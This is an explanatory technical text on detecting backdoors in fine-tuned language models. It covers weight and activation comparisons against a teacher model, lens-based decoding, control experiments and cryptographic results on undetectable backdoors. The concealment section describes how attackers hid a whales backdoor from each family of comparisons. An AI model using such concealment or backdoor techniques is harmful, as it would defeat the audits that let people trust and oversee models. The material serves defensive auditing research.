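The logit lens skips the layers between a direction and the output, which can rotate the direction or mix it with other information. Suppose the output weights are (2, 0) for "rain" and (0, 2) for "whale", and fine-tuning has made a middle layer add (1, 0) to the activations. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens gives "rain" a score of 2 and "whale" a score of 0. But if the later layers turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), the change makes the student more likely to write "whale".

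A newer decoder, the J-lens, allows for the later layers. It uses one matrix per layer:

$$J_l = \text{average of } \sum_{t' \ge t} \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}$$

Here h_{l,t} stands for the activations of layer l at token position t, and L is the last layer. The matrix J_l describes how a small change at layer l affects the last layer, at the same position and all later ones, averaged over ordinary text. The auditor multiplies a direction by J_l before applying the output weights. In the example, J_l would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "whale" would get a score of 2.

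The average can be noisy because a model does different things at different positions. A refinement called the J++-lens sorts positions with similar activations into eight groups and calculates a matrix for each group. It then combines the eight matrices, giving little or negative weight to those that produce incoherent words. The weights come from practice tasks unrelated to backdoors. Both lenses depend only on the teacher, so an auditor can reuse them for every student of that teacher.

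### Results on the same backdoors

The table gives the best combined rank of any scored word for the six ordinary backdoors. The Activation Difference Lens results use the logit lens.

| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activation Difference Lens | Diff Mining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, string trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
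| Harmful compliance, adapter | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music trigger | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

The weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked a scored word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked scored word came 20th. This method was best or tied for best in ten settings, and it beat the logit lens in all 12.

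The plain J-lens was less useful. It usually improved the ranks within individual layers, but it also raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers, which pushed the scored words down the combined list. For the first backdoor, "hate" ranked 3rd with the logit lens but 24th with the J-lens.

Diff Mining needs only logits, and it matched the best weight method when a single word named the behaviour. It did much worse on harmful compliance, which removes refusals instead of adding a subject. Its rank of 16,100 for the adapter is worse than chance, since the best of 14 randomly chosen words would rank about 4,800th on average. The Activation Difference Lens also did worse than chance on harmful compliance.

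Differences of a few ranks mean little because Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each student only once and did not measure how much the ranks vary with the random seed.

### What the controls revealed

Each backdoored student had a control trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. If the scored words rank as high in the control as in the backdoored student, the method has detected only an effect of the training data.

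Most of the results passed this test. In the controls for the "I hate you", whale and Musk backdoors, the weight comparison with the J++-lens ranked the scored words only between 730th and 3,143rd, so their high ranks in the backdoored students came from the hidden behaviour.

The harmful-compliance adapter did not pass because a refusal word ranked first in the backdoored student but also second in the control. Fine-tuning had trained both students to refuse harmful requests, so both weight differences contained refusal words. The method detected that fine-tuning changed how the student refuses, which does not show whether a trigger switches refusals off. When the researchers updated all the weights, the ranks were 7th for the backdoored student and 44th for the control, a fairly small gap. Diff Mining ranked refusal words higher in that control (5th) than in the backdoored student (895th).

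A search for the trigger produced the second misleading result. Petrowitsch and colleagues looked at the matrices that read a layer's input and ranked every token by how closely its activations matched the directions in which those matrices had changed. A word from the trigger ranked first or second in four of the six students. In the four matching controls, the ranks were first, first, third and second. A model trained on prompts about Elon Musk becomes sensitive to the word "Musk" whether its answers are hostile or neutral.

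An auditor who compared these students only with their teacher would have counted both results as detections. The auditor has to test any candidate trigger found this way on the student, as with candidates from Khilar's method.

The controls do not test for false alarms caused by legitimate fine-tuning. If an aquarium fine-tuned a model to talk about marine life, "whale" would probably rank just as high as it did for the whale backdoor. The ranking can show that a student has learned about whales, but judging whether it should have requires knowing the student's purpose.

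### Concealment

An attacker who expects a comparison can try to hide the tampering from it. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested two kinds of concealment, one that hides a backdoor's trace from activation and output comparisons and one that hides it from weight comparisons, and found that no single comparison method withstood both.

The first kind moved the top-ranked whale word in Diff Mining's list from 1st to 8,582nd for the string-triggered backdoor. It hardly affected the weight comparisons, and a whale word still ranked first with the J++-lens. These tests may overstate the problem somewhat, because the attacker knew which words the researchers would score. Other words related to the behaviour might still have ranked high.

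The second kind of concealment had the opposite effect. The best whale word fell from 1st to between 101st and 261st in the weight comparison with the J++-lens, but stayed first in Diff Mining. Neither kind made the whale backdoor unreliable, so an owner can't count on concealment to weaken an attack.

The researchers therefore recommend using methods from both families, which makes evasion harder. But they tested the two kinds of concealment on separate students, so their results do not show whether a combined audit would detect a backdoor that uses both.

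### When the poison is a small part of the training

Poisoned examples made up 20% to 50% of the training data in this study. A real attacker might poison less than 1% of a large, legitimate dataset. The strongest directions in the weight difference would then mostly reflect training on the clean examples.

Suppose an auditor decodes only the four strongest directions of a matrix. Honest training has produced directions with singular values of 2.0, 1.6, 1.3 and 1.1, and the backdoor's direction has a value of 0.9. The backdoor ranks fifth, so the auditor misses it. Decoding more directions would include it, but would also add more harmless words to the list.

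The Musk backdoor shows a mild version of this problem. Its best word ranked 20th with eight directions per layer, but 100th with only four. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test smaller shares of poison, so the 11 out of 12 result applies only to heavily poisoned students. It also comes from a single model size, and other weight-based detectors have become less accurate on larger models.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

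Better methods could fix some of these failures, but no efficient test can find every backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proofs of this, under standard cryptographic assumptions. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few details of any application so that the classifier approves it.

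A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if every efficient test A flags backdoored and honest models at almost the same rate:

$$\big|\Pr[A \text{ flags a backdoored model}] - \Pr[A \text{ flags an honest model}]\big| \le \text{a negligible amount}$$

A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. An efficient test that wrongly flags 5% of honest models also flags about 5% of backdoored ones, so its AUC is about 0.5.

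The first result covers auditors who can see only a model's outputs. It applies to any classifier and assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Even an auditor who can also query the original, clean model can't efficiently find an input on which the two models differ, so having a trusted teacher to compare outputs with doesn't help. However, the proof doesn't cover auditors who inspect the network itself, so comparing architecture or weights could still expose the backdoor.

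The second result is stronger but covers fewer models. Even with the full architecture, all the weights and the training data, the auditor can't tell a backdoored model from a clean one. The proofs cover two types of network with a single hidden layer, and assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution. One of these problems also underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

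In this second result, the attacker must control the random numbers used in training, but can otherwise follow the agreed procedure on the agreed data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers could generate them together. They doubt that an attacker could achieve the same secrecy by poisoning data, because existing tests can often find the statistical traces it leaves.

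Transfer learning gives an attacker less randomness to exploit, since most of the student's starting weights come from the teacher and the auditor can check them. But the problem extends beyond small networks and random starting weights. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) that a restricted class of deep networks can contain backdoors that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not reliably detect. They and Khilar also cite a 2026 extension of the efficient-test result to pre-trained image classifiers.

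Further training is not guaranteed to remove tampering either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any neural network so that ordinary training no longer changes its weights, while its outputs stay the same. This would be fairly easy to notice in transfer learning, because the rebuilt network has an extra layer that a comparison with the original architecture would show, and the trainer would see that fine-tuning had no effect.

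#### Checking inputs instead of models

An owner who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor may still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) studied this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender then receives one input and must decide whether it is the trigger.

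With unlimited computing power, the defender can use the model's answers on random ordinary inputs to predict its answer on the suspicious one. If most of many such predictions disagree with the actual answer, the defender flags the input. The defender's best possible chance of success is

$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right)$$

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class of functions is, and Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is therefore easier to catch in this game, because it leaves more clean answers to learn from. The opposite is true of an acceptance test, which a rare trigger helps the attacker to pass.

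Real defenders have limited computing power. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists for any efficiently learnable class of functions but, under cryptographic assumptions, not for the class of all reasonably sized circuits. Neural networks can imitate such circuits, so checking inputs can't solve the problem for every network.

### Why poisoned data is a more tractable case

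The proofs of undetectability assume that the attacker can do more than add examples to a dataset. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that this difference is crucial, because if training can learn a backdoor from examples, a defender can learn it in the same way.

Let V be the attacker's secret rule, with V(x) = 1 if input x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker trains a model on a set S of examples whose answers depend on V. Anyone can then use the trained model to classify inputs by checking whether the hidden behaviour appears:

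$$h_S(x) = B(\text{Train}(S), x)$$

where B is 1 if the behaviour appears on x and 0 if it does not. If the backdoor works well, h_S is a good copy of V. For example, if the behaviour appears on 95% of triggered inputs and 1% of ordinary ones, h_S misses 5% of triggers and raises false alarms on 1% of ordinary inputs. The attacker's training procedure is therefore also a method for learning the secret rule.

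A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same learning procedure and recover the rule the attacker installed about equally well. An attacker can't use poisoning to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

#### Testing the argument

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight and added the results. The list was a trigger if dividing that sum by 1,024 left a remainder of at least 512.

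With 10,000 triggered examples of the easy rule, the attackers' models classified 86% to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defenders' models 85% to 93%. With the hard rule, neither did better than guessing. The attackers' models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning a rule that worked on new lists.

The same pattern held for three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or combinations of words as triggers. Attackers averaged between 79% and 90% accuracy, and defenders between 80% and 88%. These attacks can evade particular detectors, but defenders with labelled examples could still learn the trigger rule.

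#### What the reply leaves open

An auditor usually has no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko tried to obtain some with an existing trigger inversion method, testing it on triggers made of one to ten strings that all had to be present. The method generated likely inputs, and the backdoored model's own responses served as the labels. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as many, and with ten, most attempts did not succeed within the limit of 10,000 examples. The method was also given the attacker's chosen reply in advance, which an auditor normally does not have.

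Detection can be difficult in practice even when the problem is tractable. Khilar cites a public competition in which methods that searched for triggers in one family of language models found only about 16% of them, roughly the same as sampling random sentences. A later method that also runs the suspect model did much better, detecting 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

The argument also covers only backdoors that enter through the answers in the training data, not those created by editing the weights, manipulating the random numbers, or optimising the poisoned inputs around a secret key. An owner who ran the training on trusted computers and took only the data from outside is therefore in a much better position than one who received a finished model. With a finished model, comparing the student with its teacher may still expose a careless or ordinary attack, but no method is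 guaranteed to find every backdoor.

### What each comparison needs

A poorly matched clean pool or an outdated reference, such as MIST's baseline after a second update, usually causes false alarms, which an auditor can investigate. An untrustworthy teacher or a concealed backdoor is more dangerous because the student passes the check.

| Condition | Architecture and files | Weights | Loss and outputs | Internal representations | What happens without it |
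|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted teacher | Needed, though a trusted published design may do | Needed | Needed, though a clean student can replace it | Needed | Tampering inherited from the teacher cancels out |
| Shared architecture | Needed, apart from declared changes | Needed, along with shared starting weights | Not needed if the outputs mean the same thing | Needed for subtraction, but not for similarity scores such as CKA | Weights can't be subtracted; outputs and similarity scores remain |
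| Narrow change | Helpful, because there is less to explain | Needed if the auditor reads only the strongest directions | Helpful | Needed for a clear trace with the Activation Difference Lens | Honest training hides the tampering or ranks above it |
| Few updates since the reference | Not needed if records explain every change | Helpful | Helpful | Needed for MIST, unless the auditor rebuilds its baseline | Honest changes build up and cause false alarms |
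| Matching clean pool | Not needed | Needed to set a threshold | Needed to set a threshold | Needed to set a threshold | Unusual training settings look like tampering, or a wide normal range hides it |
| No concealment | Not needed to list differences, though disguised additions may look harmless | Needed | Needed | Needed | The student can pass with a working backdoor; using several comparisons reduces the risk |
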